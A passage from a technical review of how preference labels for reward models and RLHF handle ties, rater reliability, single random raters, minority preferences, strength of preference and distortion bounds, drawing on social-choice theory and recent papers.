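Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked what goes wrong if raters really follow Rao and Kupper's model but the interface makes them choose. They assume that indifferent raters then pick at random, so B's share of the labels is P(B) + ½P(tie), as under the half-vote rule. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels gives not the true gap d but

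d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so forced choice understates every preference without reversing any. In the example, it turns 0.249 into 0.150. The error never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.84 at the example's ν.

They propose correcting for this by solving the formula for d during training. On a public dataset without ties, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4% with the best of three values of ν. They also trained a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and had two language models compare the answers. Excluding undecided comparisons, the corrected version won 55.8% of the time according to one judge and 53.7% according to the other.

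To test the tie model itself, the researchers asked the same two language models which pairs in the dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model marked 847 and the other 3,553. The tie-aware version of DPO beat the ordinary one by a wider margin as the share of these pairs in the training samples grew. This trend fits the theory, but the researchers name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation.

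Chen, Yang and colleagues built both tie models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For each sentence to be translated, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. For summaries, they treated as ties the pairs that an already trained model separated least. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, made performance worse. When they added the tied pairs using either tie model instead, performance roughly matched that of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the starting model.

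The ordinary model, trained on clear pairs alone, strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, a fault that the usual performance scores did not show. On new tied translations, the implied gap between the two responses averaged close to zero because the direction of the preference varied from pair to pair, but its standard deviation was 13.2 at β = 0.1, against 1.3 with Rao and Kupper's model. The ordinary model recognised only 33% of tied pairs as ties, compared with 72% for the Rao–Kupper version, although it was better at recognising clear pairs (87% against 75%).

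Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, developed another version of DPO from Rao and Kupper's model. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, with 0% to 30% of them ties. Their method had a higher average than ordinary DPO on six general benchmarks at every proportion of ties. The biggest difference, 71.0 against 66.2 for Mistral, appeared when the data had no ties. There the threshold can only have acted as a margin that the winner has to clear, so most of that advantage did not come from learning from ties. The comparison on human votes from Chatbot Arena is more informative. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, the new method's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while ordinary DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%.

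These experiments give good reason not to assign a tie an arbitrary winner. They provide much less evidence about the half-vote rule, because the ordinary DPO runs treated tied pairs as wins rather than labelling them 0.5. *RENEW* (2026) compares labels of 0.5 with leaving ties out, but for models that predict what happens next in three simple puzzle games. Over five runs per setting, neither treatment was consistently better, and most differences were within the margin of error. The ties were exact, since a program declared one whenever two predictions were equally wrong. Human ties are less exact, so the result may not carry over to language models.

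Liu, Pan and colleagues object to Rao and Kupper's model because a reward model has to rank responses, not predict ties. They also object that the threshold is one more number to tune, and that a scale with five levels would need several. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) largely answers the complaint about tuning. It divides the possible score gaps into bands, one for each answer from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with a tie band in the middle, and learns the boundaries from the data along with the scores. With only three answers and symmetric boundaries, this is Rao and Kupper's model. The boundaries need a penalty on their size, because otherwise a model that fits all its data can keep lowering the loss by increasing scores and boundaries together.

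They trained three language models on each of two human-labelled datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons and beat a soft-label method in 11. The soft labels were fixed numbers for strength of preference, such as 0.95 for the strongest, rather than vote shares. The result is therefore not evidence against using vote shares. In one of the datasets, HelpSteer3, "equal" can be the rounded average of raters who disagreed, so the tie band was probably fitted to split votes as well as to indifference.

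In one comparison with a plain Bradley–Terry model, the new method made 282 errors instead of 433, and the average score gap on an error fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in errors is a clear improvement, but some of the drop in the score gap may reflect a smaller scale of scores, which the penalty encourages.

All these methods take a tie as a sign that two scores are close. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, dispute this for public arenas, which count a draw as half a win when they rate models. Using about 160,000 votes from three datasets and four rating systems, they found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 0.5% to 3%, even though those votes included draws. The closeness of two models' ratings was almost no help in predicting whether a given vote would be a draw. Draws were 37% more likely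 on the easiest questions than on the rest, presumably because any model can answer them. The correlation between ties and closeness in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* is compatible with this, since a pattern in averages over many votes can be too weak to predict a single vote.

The finding is less damaging for reward models than for arena ratings. An arena gives each model one rating for all questions, so a draw on an easy question is weak evidence about that rating. A reward model scores two responses to the same prompt, and if both answer an easy question correctly, their scores on that prompt should be close. The finding does undermine using a single tie parameter for all prompts.

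### Weighting raters by their reliability

So far every rater has had an equal say. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's reliability, and weight their answers accordingly, without knowing any of the right answers. In its simplest form, with one accuracy per rater, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Give each pair a provisional probability that B is better, such as B's share of the votes.
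2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate how often each rater is right.
3. Recompute the probabilities, giving the vote of a rater with accuracy p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. A rater who guesses gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

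This is valuable when some raters are careless. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to arenas. It gives each rater an ability θ and sets the chance that the rater prefers model i to model j at σ(θ(R_i − R_j)), where R is a model's rating. The method estimates abilities and ratings together. In simulations with disturbed raters, it identified the anomalous raters and cut the inconsistency of the ratings to 30% of its level under the standard system.

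But the procedure treats agreement with other raters as accuracy. Suppose the 30 choosers judge several hundred pairs, each contrasting the same two styles, and 18 always prefer the plain style while 12 always prefer the ornate one. The first step gives the plain response a probability of 60% on every pair. The second step assigns the 18 an accuracy of 60% and the 12 an accuracy of 40%. The third step gives the 12 negative weights, so their votes for the ornate response count as evidence against it. After one round, all 30 votes favour the plain response, and a stable difference in taste has become near certainty, with odds of 1.5 to the 30th power, or about 190,000 to 1.

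Methods can handle honest indifference just as badly. If the builder allows "tie" as a possible right answer, the 50 indifferent raters in the example make it the most likely answer, and all 30 raters who expressed a preference appear to be mistaken. The model of Liu, Li and colleagues counts a tie as 0.5, so the best-fitting ability for a rater who always reports ties is exactly zero. They recommend warning or excluding raters whose ability is below a cut-off. They also suggest that platforms could reward raters in proportion to ability, but raters paid that way would soon learn not to report ties.

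*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as preserving minority views, but the method has a similar weakness. It converts each judgement to a number, with 0.5 for a tie, and starts with the median as a provisional consensus. It then gives raters less weight the further they are from that consensus, and none beyond a cut-off that depends on how spread out the distances are. In the example, more than half of the judgements are exactly 0.5, so the spread is zero and every rater who chose a side is beyond the cut-off. A second stage readmits these raters, but it ranks raters by closeness to the consensus and gives the lowest-ranked very little weight. With the published settings, A's 12 strong supporters, who supply 15% of the judgements, would contribute about 2% of the final label.

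Repeating some pairs with the responses in the opposite order can help distinguish careless raters from those with unusual tastes, which agreement with the consensus cannot do. Someone who really prefers an ornate style will usually choose the same response both times, while someone who clicks at random will contradict themselves about half the time. A builder can therefore use the repeats to filter out guesses while keeping the labels of raters who sincerely disagree with the majority.

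## The case for taking one rater at random

Majority labels and soft labels combine several judgements, but a dataset builder can instead use one person's judgement as the label. Much preference data already has this form. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a preference dataset this way, with an annotator chosen uniformly at random for each query. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four judgements on each pair in the MultiPref dataset, to imitate how developers usually collect data.

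Most projects that take one rater at random do so to save money, but there is also a principled reason to do it. A fair draw gives every rater the same chance of setting the label, so over many pairs each view receives labels in proportion to its support among the raters.

### The same average, with more noise

Suppose the builder draws only from choosers, a share q of whom prefer B. The label is then B with probability q and A otherwise. Since the loss is linear in the label, its expected value equals the loss for a soft label of q. The same gap therefore minimizes the expected loss under both methods, and it is 0.405 when q is 60%.

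The soft label and the single label differ in variance. At a gap of 0.405, the soft label no longer changes the scores. A single label always does, because the slope of its loss is −0.4 if the drawn rater chose B and 0.6 if the rater chose A. These changes cancel out over many draws, but any one label is a poor estimate of how raters split on its pair, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points.

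Across 1,000 pairs that contrast the same features, B's share of the labels has a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points. A reward model learns from all those pairs together, so it can pool the raters' judgments without a vote count on each pair first. This works less well for a pair that resembles nothing else in the dataset.

Taking one rater per pair can save a lot of money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. A hundred judgements on one pair would then cost $10 to $70, and the same money would buy one judgement on each of a hundred pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a price of $2 to $5 per comparison and describes a pipeline in which three annotators judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so only unanimous pairs are kept. If three choosers from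 the example judged each pair, 28% of pairs would be kept, and B would win 77% of them. Drawing one chooser per pair needs a third of the judgements, keeps all the pairs, and leaves B's share at 60%.

### Drawn once or at every pass

A builder with several judgements on a pair can draw one before training and keep it, or redraw on each pass through the data. Suppose 60% of the judgements favour B, but the first draw gives A. If the builder keeps that label, every pass raises A's score relative to B's, and a model with enough capacity to memorise the pair can keep widening the gap, as with any hard label. If the builder redraws, ten passes will use B six times on average. The mean label over those passes has a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.49 for a single draw, and further passes bring it closer to the soft label of 0.6.

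Drawing one rater at the start and redrawing at each pass are the same procedure when training makes only one pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a single pass because reward models overfit very quickly. Over several passes, redrawing protects against memorising one person's answer, but the builder has to pay for all the judgements in the pool, which removes the saving. Anyone who has those judgements can compute the soft label, which has the same average and none of the noise, so redrawing is mainly useful with software that accepts only hard labels.

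### When the drawn rater does not choose

So far the drawn rater has always preferred one response, but in the full example 70% of draws yield a tie or no answer. The builder needs a rule for these cases, and four are in common use or easy to imagine.

| Rule | B | A | Tie | No label | Best gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record ties, leave out abstentions | 18% | 12% | 50% | 20% | 0.150 |
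| Drop the pair unless the rater chose | 18% | 12% | – | 70% | 0.405 |
| Flip a coin for every rater who did not choose | 53% | 47% | – | – | 0.120 |
| Redraw until someone chooses | 60% | 40% | – | – | 0.405 |

Recording a tie as 0.5 reproduces the half-vote rule on average, and flipping a coin to settle the tie reproduces the forced choice. The coin gives the same average but adds noise, because it labels each tie 0 or 1 instead of 0.5.

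Dropping the pair and redrawing lead to the same gap, but they give the pair different weights. If the builder drops pairs, a type of comparison on which 30% of raters choose supplies labels 30% as often as one on which everyone chooses, so comparisons that few people care about have little influence on training. Redrawing gives every pair one full label, but in the example it requires asking about 3.3 raters per label.

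Redrawing also lets only the raters with a preference decide the label, and the dataset doesn't record the indifferent raters the builder skipped. If 99 of 100 raters are indifferent and one prefers A, redrawing always labels the pair A, just as it would if all 100 preferred A. A builder who redraws should at least store the number of draws, since a long run of ties is good evidence that few people care.

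A compromise is to draw another rater only when the chosen one abstains. The example then gives B 22.5%, A 15% and a tie 62.5%. This keeps indifference in the data, but it assumes that the abstainers would have answered like the raters who did answer.

### Scoring against one rater

The best-developed argument for using a single rater comes from research on evaluation. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) ask how to score a classifier when people disagree about the right answer. For subjective tasks, they define a classifier's utility as its expected score against a randomly selected rater. They prove that scoring the classifier against one random rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of this utility, while scoring it against a panel's majority can be biased.

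The counterexample uses a classifier that always answers "positive" on items that 60% of people call positive. It agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It scores 64.8% against the majority of a three-person panel, and its score approaches 100% as the panel grows, although it still agrees with only 60% of people.

Scoring against a panel's majority vote instead of a random rater can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose one model always prefers the plain response and another always prefers the ornate one. All raters prefer the plain response on a fifth of the pairs, and 40% prefer it on each remaining pair. The first model agrees with a random rater 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and the second 48%. Against three-person majorities, the first scores 48.2% and the second 51.8%. The ranking reverses because a majority vote discards how strongly raters agree, and they are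 unanimous where the first model wins but narrowly divided where it loses.

Resnick and colleagues say that agreement with a random rater is no longer the goal when an item has an objectively correct answer and every error does equal harm. In that case, they find that no panel size, including one, is always best. They also say that training is not their focus. The first half of their result still applies to training, since the expected logistic loss against a random rater equals the soft-label loss. But an unbiased loss does not guarantee that the resulting model behaves well.

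They recommend using every judgement when several raters have judged an item, by scoring the classifier against each rater and averaging the scores, which lowers the variance. The equivalent in training is to keep every vote. The result therefore supports single raters over majorities, but gives no reason to prefer one draw to a soft label when the builder already has both.

### Many pairs or many raters

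The choice is harder before the builder has bought any judgements. A budget of 30,000 judgements could cover 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, the best way to compare two classifiers is to collect one label on each of many items. It assumes each rater gives the correct label with probability q, where q is above one half. Taking the majority of three raters multiplies the better classifier's average lead per item by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items instead multiplies the ratio of lead to noise by the square root of 3, or about 1.73. The result can fail if items are expensive, but generating two more responses usually costs little compared with paying a rater.

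*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) found a similar pattern in training. It compared two ways of using 12,000 judgements: labelling 12,000 examples once, or labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority vote. Single labels gave better results for all three models on all four language tasks. On detecting offensive statements, for instance, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. The tasks were classification and question answering, so the result is only suggestive for preferences. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) had already reached the same conclusion, provided that the workers' quality exceeds a threshold.

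*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) theoretically compares a model trained on all m labels for each of n items with one trained on the majority labels. When the model matches the way people produce labels, the variance of the direction it learns falls roughly as 1/(nm) if it uses every label, but only as 1/(n√m) if it uses majorities. For a fixed total of nm labels, each label is then equally useful whether it goes to a new item or to one that already has labels, provided the labels aren't reduced to majorities. With nine raters per item, training on majorities gives about three times the variance. It also inflates the scores by a factor of about √m, which makes the gaps between responses too wide.

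Majority votes do better than the method that uses every label when the model is wrong about how people label. Extra labels on the same item then stop reducing that method's variance, while majority votes still improve slowly. This is a reason to prefer a majority once an item has several labels, but only a weak reason to buy several, because new items help whether the model is right or wrong.

More pairs help only if they are informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an initial set produced almost no gain, while 290,000 carefully selected pairs were enough to beat the previous best open reward model.

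For some purposes, several raters per item are clearly better. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest budget that gives reproducible evaluations when people disagree. On every dataset, 1,000 judgements or fewer in total were enough by at least one measure, but nearly always with more than ten raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, and by one measure of error the best number of raters on the DICES dataset rose from 40 to 100. These results conflict with Dorner and Hardt's less than they seem to, because Dorner and Hardt want to find the classifier that is more often correct, and a single label per item is enough for that. A score that reflects the whole spread of opinion needs several opinions on each item.

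Indifference is another reason to collect labels from several raters for some pairs. If each pair has one label and half of the labels are ties, the builder can't tell whether half the raters would call any given pair a tie, or whether every rater would call the same half of the pairs ties. One solution is to collect one label per pair for most of the dataset and ten or more per pair for a small random sample.

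Chen, Yu and Bowman labelled 10,000 examples once, then collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 whose labels looked most likely to be wrong. When they chose these examples by training loss, the results were slightly better on average than with single labels alone. With preferences, though, a label can look wrong because the rater has unusual tastes, and two more raters will usually outvote that person.

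### Why nobody gains by misreporting

Voting theorists call this rule "random dictatorship", since the one person drawn decides. Raters can't gain by lying, because a report only counts if its rater is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. Gibbard proved in 1977 that when people have strict rankings of three or more options, this is the only rule that treats everyone equally, never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, and leaves no one a reason to lie.

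The advantage disappears when raters cast plain votes between two responses, because voting for the response they like less can't help them under majority rule either. It returns if the label depends on how strongly raters say they prefer a response. By total benefit, A wins the example by 60 to 18, but if each of B's 18 supporters claimed a benefit of 5, B would win by 90 to 60. The same exaggeration would have no effect under a random draw.

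In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning from single votes to a trained model. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and they summarise a model by its average effect on those features. Drawing one person at random and deploying that person's ideal model is strategyproof, meaning nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. This holds even if some people are more likely to be drawn than others, provided the designer fixes the probabilities before seeing the reports. Weighting raters by their agreement with others breaks that condition, because a rater could then gain influence by imitating the majority.

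They also prove that ordinary RLHF comes close to this rule. If training and deployment involve the same mix of questions, a model fitted to pooled labels has the same average effect across all questions as one that answers each question by sampling a labeller and following that person's choice. The result also assumes that the model picks each response with the probability implied by the Bradley–Terry scores.

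The proof of strategyproofness assumes that no rater is exactly indifferent on any question. A footnote allows an arbitrary tie-break for any rater who is, on the grounds that it does not affect welfare. An indifferent rater has nothing to gain from lying, but the tie-break matters to the other raters. In the example, it would decide 50 of the 80 draws that produce a judgement.

Random serial dictatorship is an older rule that covers this case. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, describe how it works:

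1. Put the people in random order.
2. Let the first person narrow the options to their favourites.
3. Let each later person narrow whatever remains.
4. If several options are still left at the end, choose among them by lot.

With two responses, this amounts to redrawing raters until one states a preference. There is a reasonable argument for redrawing when a rater is indifferent, because the rule remains strategyproof and the rater loses nothing by passing the decision on. The argument does not cover raters who abstain, since they may have a stake in the outcome even though they couldn't judge between the responses.

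With more options, the rule can choose lotteries that are worse for everyone than some other lottery. Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four people and four options, no extension of random dictatorship that treats people and options equally can avoid both this waste and manipulation. (Drawing one rater's whole ranking runs into the same difficulty when the ranking contains ties.)

Honest reports do not guarantee a good outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a small group strongly prefers one option and a large majority weakly prefers the other. The running example is a mild case. Redrawing gives an expected benefit of 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 60 = 34.8, compared with 39 from tossing a fair coin and 60 from always giving A. The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied,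 including one in which 2,387 people compared responses from language models.

### What the raters are for

Whether one person's judgement is enough depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of the raters' role. On the extension account, raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. On the evidence account, they provide information about a fact or about what a community prefers. On the authority account, they have a right to decide because they represent the public. The table shows which rule each account favours and where a single random rater would fit.

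| Account | Example | Rule that Coyne favours | Place of one random rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Tone and style | Usually a single winner | A cheap guess at the designers' view, which they may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | The right dose of a medicine | Usually a single winner, on Condorcet's reasoning | Weak evidence, which more raters would strengthen |
| Evidence about preferences | Whether a phrase is offensive | The share of raters on each side | An unbiased but noisy sample of that share |
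| Authority | Whether to take a side in a political dispute | Majority rule as a starting point | Legitimate only if the raters represent the public |

The random-rater label fits best where the goal is to learn what a community prefers. The authority account supports it less clearly. Coyne argues that raters acquire authority partly by being a random or representative selection, but this argument is about choosing the whole pool. Coyne thinks people recoil from giving much authority to one randomly chosen individual and are more willing to give it to a group. A defender could reply that a dataset of 100,000 single labels is the work of a group, and that no member decides very much. But the raters never vote on anything, so it is not clear that they have decided anything together.

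Whether to redraw when a rater is indifferent also depends on which account one accepts. If raters have authority, an indifferent rater can reasonably pass the decision to the next one. But if raters are evidence of what the community prefers, redrawing discards the indifferent half, which is part of what the builder set out to measure.

### What becomes of the minority

Random-rater labels protect minorities in the dataset, but most of that protection disappears when the developer trains the policy. On pairs like the example, redrawing the rater gives A's supporters 40% of the labels, whereas majority labeling gives them none.

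Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the result for two responses. If a share p of raters prefers a response, the ideal policy produces it with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × p^(1/β),

where β is the price of moving away from the starting model. With equal starting probabilities, the odds of B against A are the odds among the labels raised to the power 1/β, which measures the strength of optimisation. The usual values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. At a power of 10, a split of 80 to 20 gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time.

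The next table applies the formula to the example. One column uses labels for which the builder kept drawing raters until one made a choice, and the other uses labels that record each tie as 0.5.

| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Share of answers that are A, redrawn labels | Share of answers that are A, ties recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 31% | 43% |
| 5 | 12% | 32% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 18% |
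| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% |

At a strength of 10, the odds are 58 to 1, so a group with 40% of the labels gets fewer than 2% of the answers. A soft label of 0.6 would produce the same policy. The treatment of ties matters more to A's supporters than sampling does. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without any penalty, even a split of 51 to 49 leads the model to give only the majority's response.

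Frozen labels could still help a minority if the model memorised each label separately, because A's supporters would then get the response they prefer on about 40% of the training prompts. On new prompts, however, the model has to rely on the features it has learnt to score, and where those features favour B, it will give B nearly every time.

Optimisation also affects choices that hardly anyone cares about. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. Raters with no real preference between them will choose almost at random. An exact 50–50 split would stay even after training, but if raters slightly favour one word out of habit, the trained model can end up using it nearly all the time.

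Their remedy changes how the policy is trained and leaves the labels alone. The usual penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model and also preserves variety in its answers, so they give each function its own weight. If the weight on variety is 1 and the starting model gives the responses equal probability, the policy produces each response in proportion to its support, and A would make up 40% of responses. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best results came from a setting between the usual one and full proportionality. They suggest noisy labels as one possible explanation, since when disagreement comes from raters' mistakes, favouring the majority removes errors much as a majority vote does.

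## Should strength of preference count?

Every method described so far favours B in the example, because 18 raters prefer B and only 12 prefer A. Someone who wants the model to do the most good would choose A, because A's supporters gain 60 in total and B's gain 18. A better way of counting votes would not settle this, because the disagreement is about whether a vote should count for more when the person casting it has more at stake.

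*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more concrete case, in which a company uses its customers' feedback to train a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the poorer students, that information may determine whether they can afford college. Training on this feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

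### The case for equal votes

The best argument for equal votes is that nobody knows how to compare benefits between people. A rater's choices reveal an order, but the scale behind that order has no natural unit. An error-free rater would make the same choices if all their benefits were ten times as large. Comparing the totals of 60 and 18 directly requires a unit to be worth the same for everyone. If a unit for A's supporters were worth less than 0.3 of a unit for B's supporters, B would have the greater total, but the votes would be the same.

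Voting theorists have long faced this difficulty. Arrow's impossibility theorem says that no voting procedure for three or more options satisfies a few basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point to a 1977 result that traces the theorem to its assumption that people's utilities cannot be compared. If they can be compared, benefits can be added up across people. A defender of equal votes can accept this but reply that the mathematics provides no method for making the comparisons.

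The Bradley–Terry model links the strength of a preference to how consistently a person chooses. A rater who prefers one response by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, and a rater who prefers it by 5 units picks it 99% of the time. These units are comparable across raters only if all raters are equally prone to error. Otherwise, a careful or decisive rater will appear to have stronger preferences than they do.

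Counting strength of preference would also give more influence to raters with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues, despite their example, warn that catering to the most extreme of them could be quite dangerous. A rater who strongly wants a chatbot to endorse a conspiracy theory would outvote several who mildly prefer the truth.

Finally, counting votes equally often selects the response with the greatest total benefit anyway. Pivato (2014) shows that if people's utilities come from certain plausible random processes, then in a large population any rule that selects majority winners will very probably pick the option with the highest total utility. The symmetry condition of Aouad and colleagues has a similar effect for a single pair. The two approaches conflict mainly when strong feelings are concentrated on one side, as in the example and the Pell Grant case.

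### The case for counting benefit

Defenders of welfare start from the label's purpose, which is to help improve a product for the many people who will use it. If benefits could be transferred, A's 12 supporters could give each of B's 18 supporters 2 units, twice what each loses under A, and still keep 24 of their 60. Everyone with a preference would then be better off with A. No such transfer takes place, so B's supporters do lose under A, but much less than A's supporters would lose under B.

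Those who favor counting strength of preference can also reply that equal votes involve comparing people too. Anyone who uses a vote count to decide which response is better for users in effect assumes that each chooser has the same amount at stake, which is a stronger assumption than a rough estimate of the stakes. Most people would agree that losing a chance of college matters more than reading an irrelevant paragraph. In the example, the conclusion would change only if the estimate of A's benefits were more than three times the true value.

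*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds a technical reason to use the average instead of, say, the welfare of the worst-off person. Comparisons reveal differences between a person's utilities but not their overall level. Adding 10 to all of one rater's utilities doesn't change that rater's choices, but it can change who is worst off, and therefore which response a rule that protects the worst-off would pick. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities always avoids this problem. Equal weights are then the natural choice. The proof assumes that one formula links utility to choice for every type of user, so it assumes the common unit that defenders of equal votes question.

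The welfare argument seems stronger in principle, at least for labels meant to serve users. But it is hard to apply, because it requires adding up benefits that ordinary preference data do not measure.

### Why vote counts cannot reveal average welfare

Suppose a builder wants the response with the higher average welfare and has one forced choice from each of an unlimited number of raters. The votes split 50–50. Halpern and colleagues explain that this split could come from a population in which nobody cares or from one divided evenly between strong, opposite preferences. The table adds two populations in which one side cares more than the other. It assumes that raters choose without error and that indifferent raters split evenly.

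| Population | Forced choices | A's average lead in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50–50 | 0 |
| Half gain 5 from A, half gain 5 from B | 50–50 | 0 |
| Half gain 5 from A, half gain 1 from B | 50–50 | 2 |
| Half gain 1 from A, half gain 5 from B | 50–50 | −2 |

A tie button would identify the first population, since everyone would press it. It would not distinguish the other three from one another, because they all produce 50 votes for each response and no ties. The hundred raters' votes also don't show how strong their preferences are. If B's supporters were the ones who gained 5 each and A's gained 1 each, B would lead by 90 to 12 in total benefit, but the builder would still see 18 votes for B, 12 for A and 50 ties.

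Real choices are partly random, which lets votes reflect strength of preference a little. If the 30 choosers follow the Bradley–Terry model, B's lukewarm supporters pick B only 73% of the time, and A wins on average by 16.8 votes to 13.2, although most choosers prefer B. But if the stake of B's supporters rises from 1 to 2, B wins by 15.9 to 14.1, even though A still has the greater total benefit, 60 against 36. A rater with 3 units at stake already picks the better response 95% of the time, and the logistic curve flattens at the top, so raising the stake further barely changes the votes.

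Halpern and colleagues state the general result that two populations can produce identical vote shares but differ in average welfare, even with only two responses, unless the chance of choosing a response increases linearly with its benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who never make mistakes, and it holds even with unlimited data.

The missing information also matters to people who care about how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them ranks the first higher. Applying such a rule requires more than one comparison per rater. Two are enough under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

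### How much welfare a method can lose

A method that cannot find the best response every time might still come close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how close with distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. If the benefits in the example are the only utilities, choosing B gives a ratio of 60/18, or about 3.3.

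When raters choose without error, the ratio has no upper limit. If 51% of people gain 0.001 from B and 49% gain 1 from A, a majority vote picks B and achieves about a thousandth of the available welfare. Gölz and colleagues get more useful bounds by assuming that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(s × difference in utility), where s measures how closely choices follow utilities (they call it β, which has another meaning in this report). When the utilities differ by 1, the largest possible difference, a rater picks the better response 73% of the time at s = 1 and 99% of the time at s = 5.

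Their main lower bound comes from a population designed to hide its best response. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from each ordinary response and nothing from the special one. The groups are just the right size for every pair to split 50–50, so the votes contain no clue about which response is special. Yet its average utility is higher than that of the others by a factor of

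(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This distortion is 2.5 at s = 5 and close to s/2 for larger values. With many responses, a guess will almost always miss the special one, so no method that collects one comparison per rater can guarantee lower distortion.

The next table gives their bounds for large s. The last column includes the usual limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model.

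| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning, which trains a policy to hold its own in votes against any other | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Ordinary RLHF | At least about s, at most a multiple of s² | Can grow exponentially with s |

The exponential result needs three responses. Nearly everyone loves the third response, mildly likes the first and gets nothing from the second. A tiny minority loves the second and gets nothing from the others. Raters compare the first two almost only with the third, and both usually lose. But the minority's votes can give the second response slightly more wins than the first, and therefore a higher score. If the starting model almost never produces the third response, the limit keeps the policy from choosing it. The policy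 must then choose between the other two, and it picks the second, which only the minority likes.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, improved the bound for the case without the limit. Their voters rank all the options, with the same kind of randomness. They prove that the Borda rule, which ordinary reward training approximates, has a distortion of at most

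s × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

or about s. At s = 10, this lowers the guarantee from 25 to 10, although the older bound is still the better one when s is below about 3.8. The Copeland rule, which training follows when each pair has a majority label, has the same upper bound, and for large s neither rule can guarantee much less. A builder who is worried about the worst case therefore has no reason here to prefer vote shares to majority labels, or the reverse.

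Alipour and Goyal also find that picking one random person's favourite does much worse, with distortion that grows in proportion to the number of options. This is a reason not to deploy one person's ideal model, but it doesn't apply to labels from randomly chosen raters, because a reward model trained on many such labels averages over many people.

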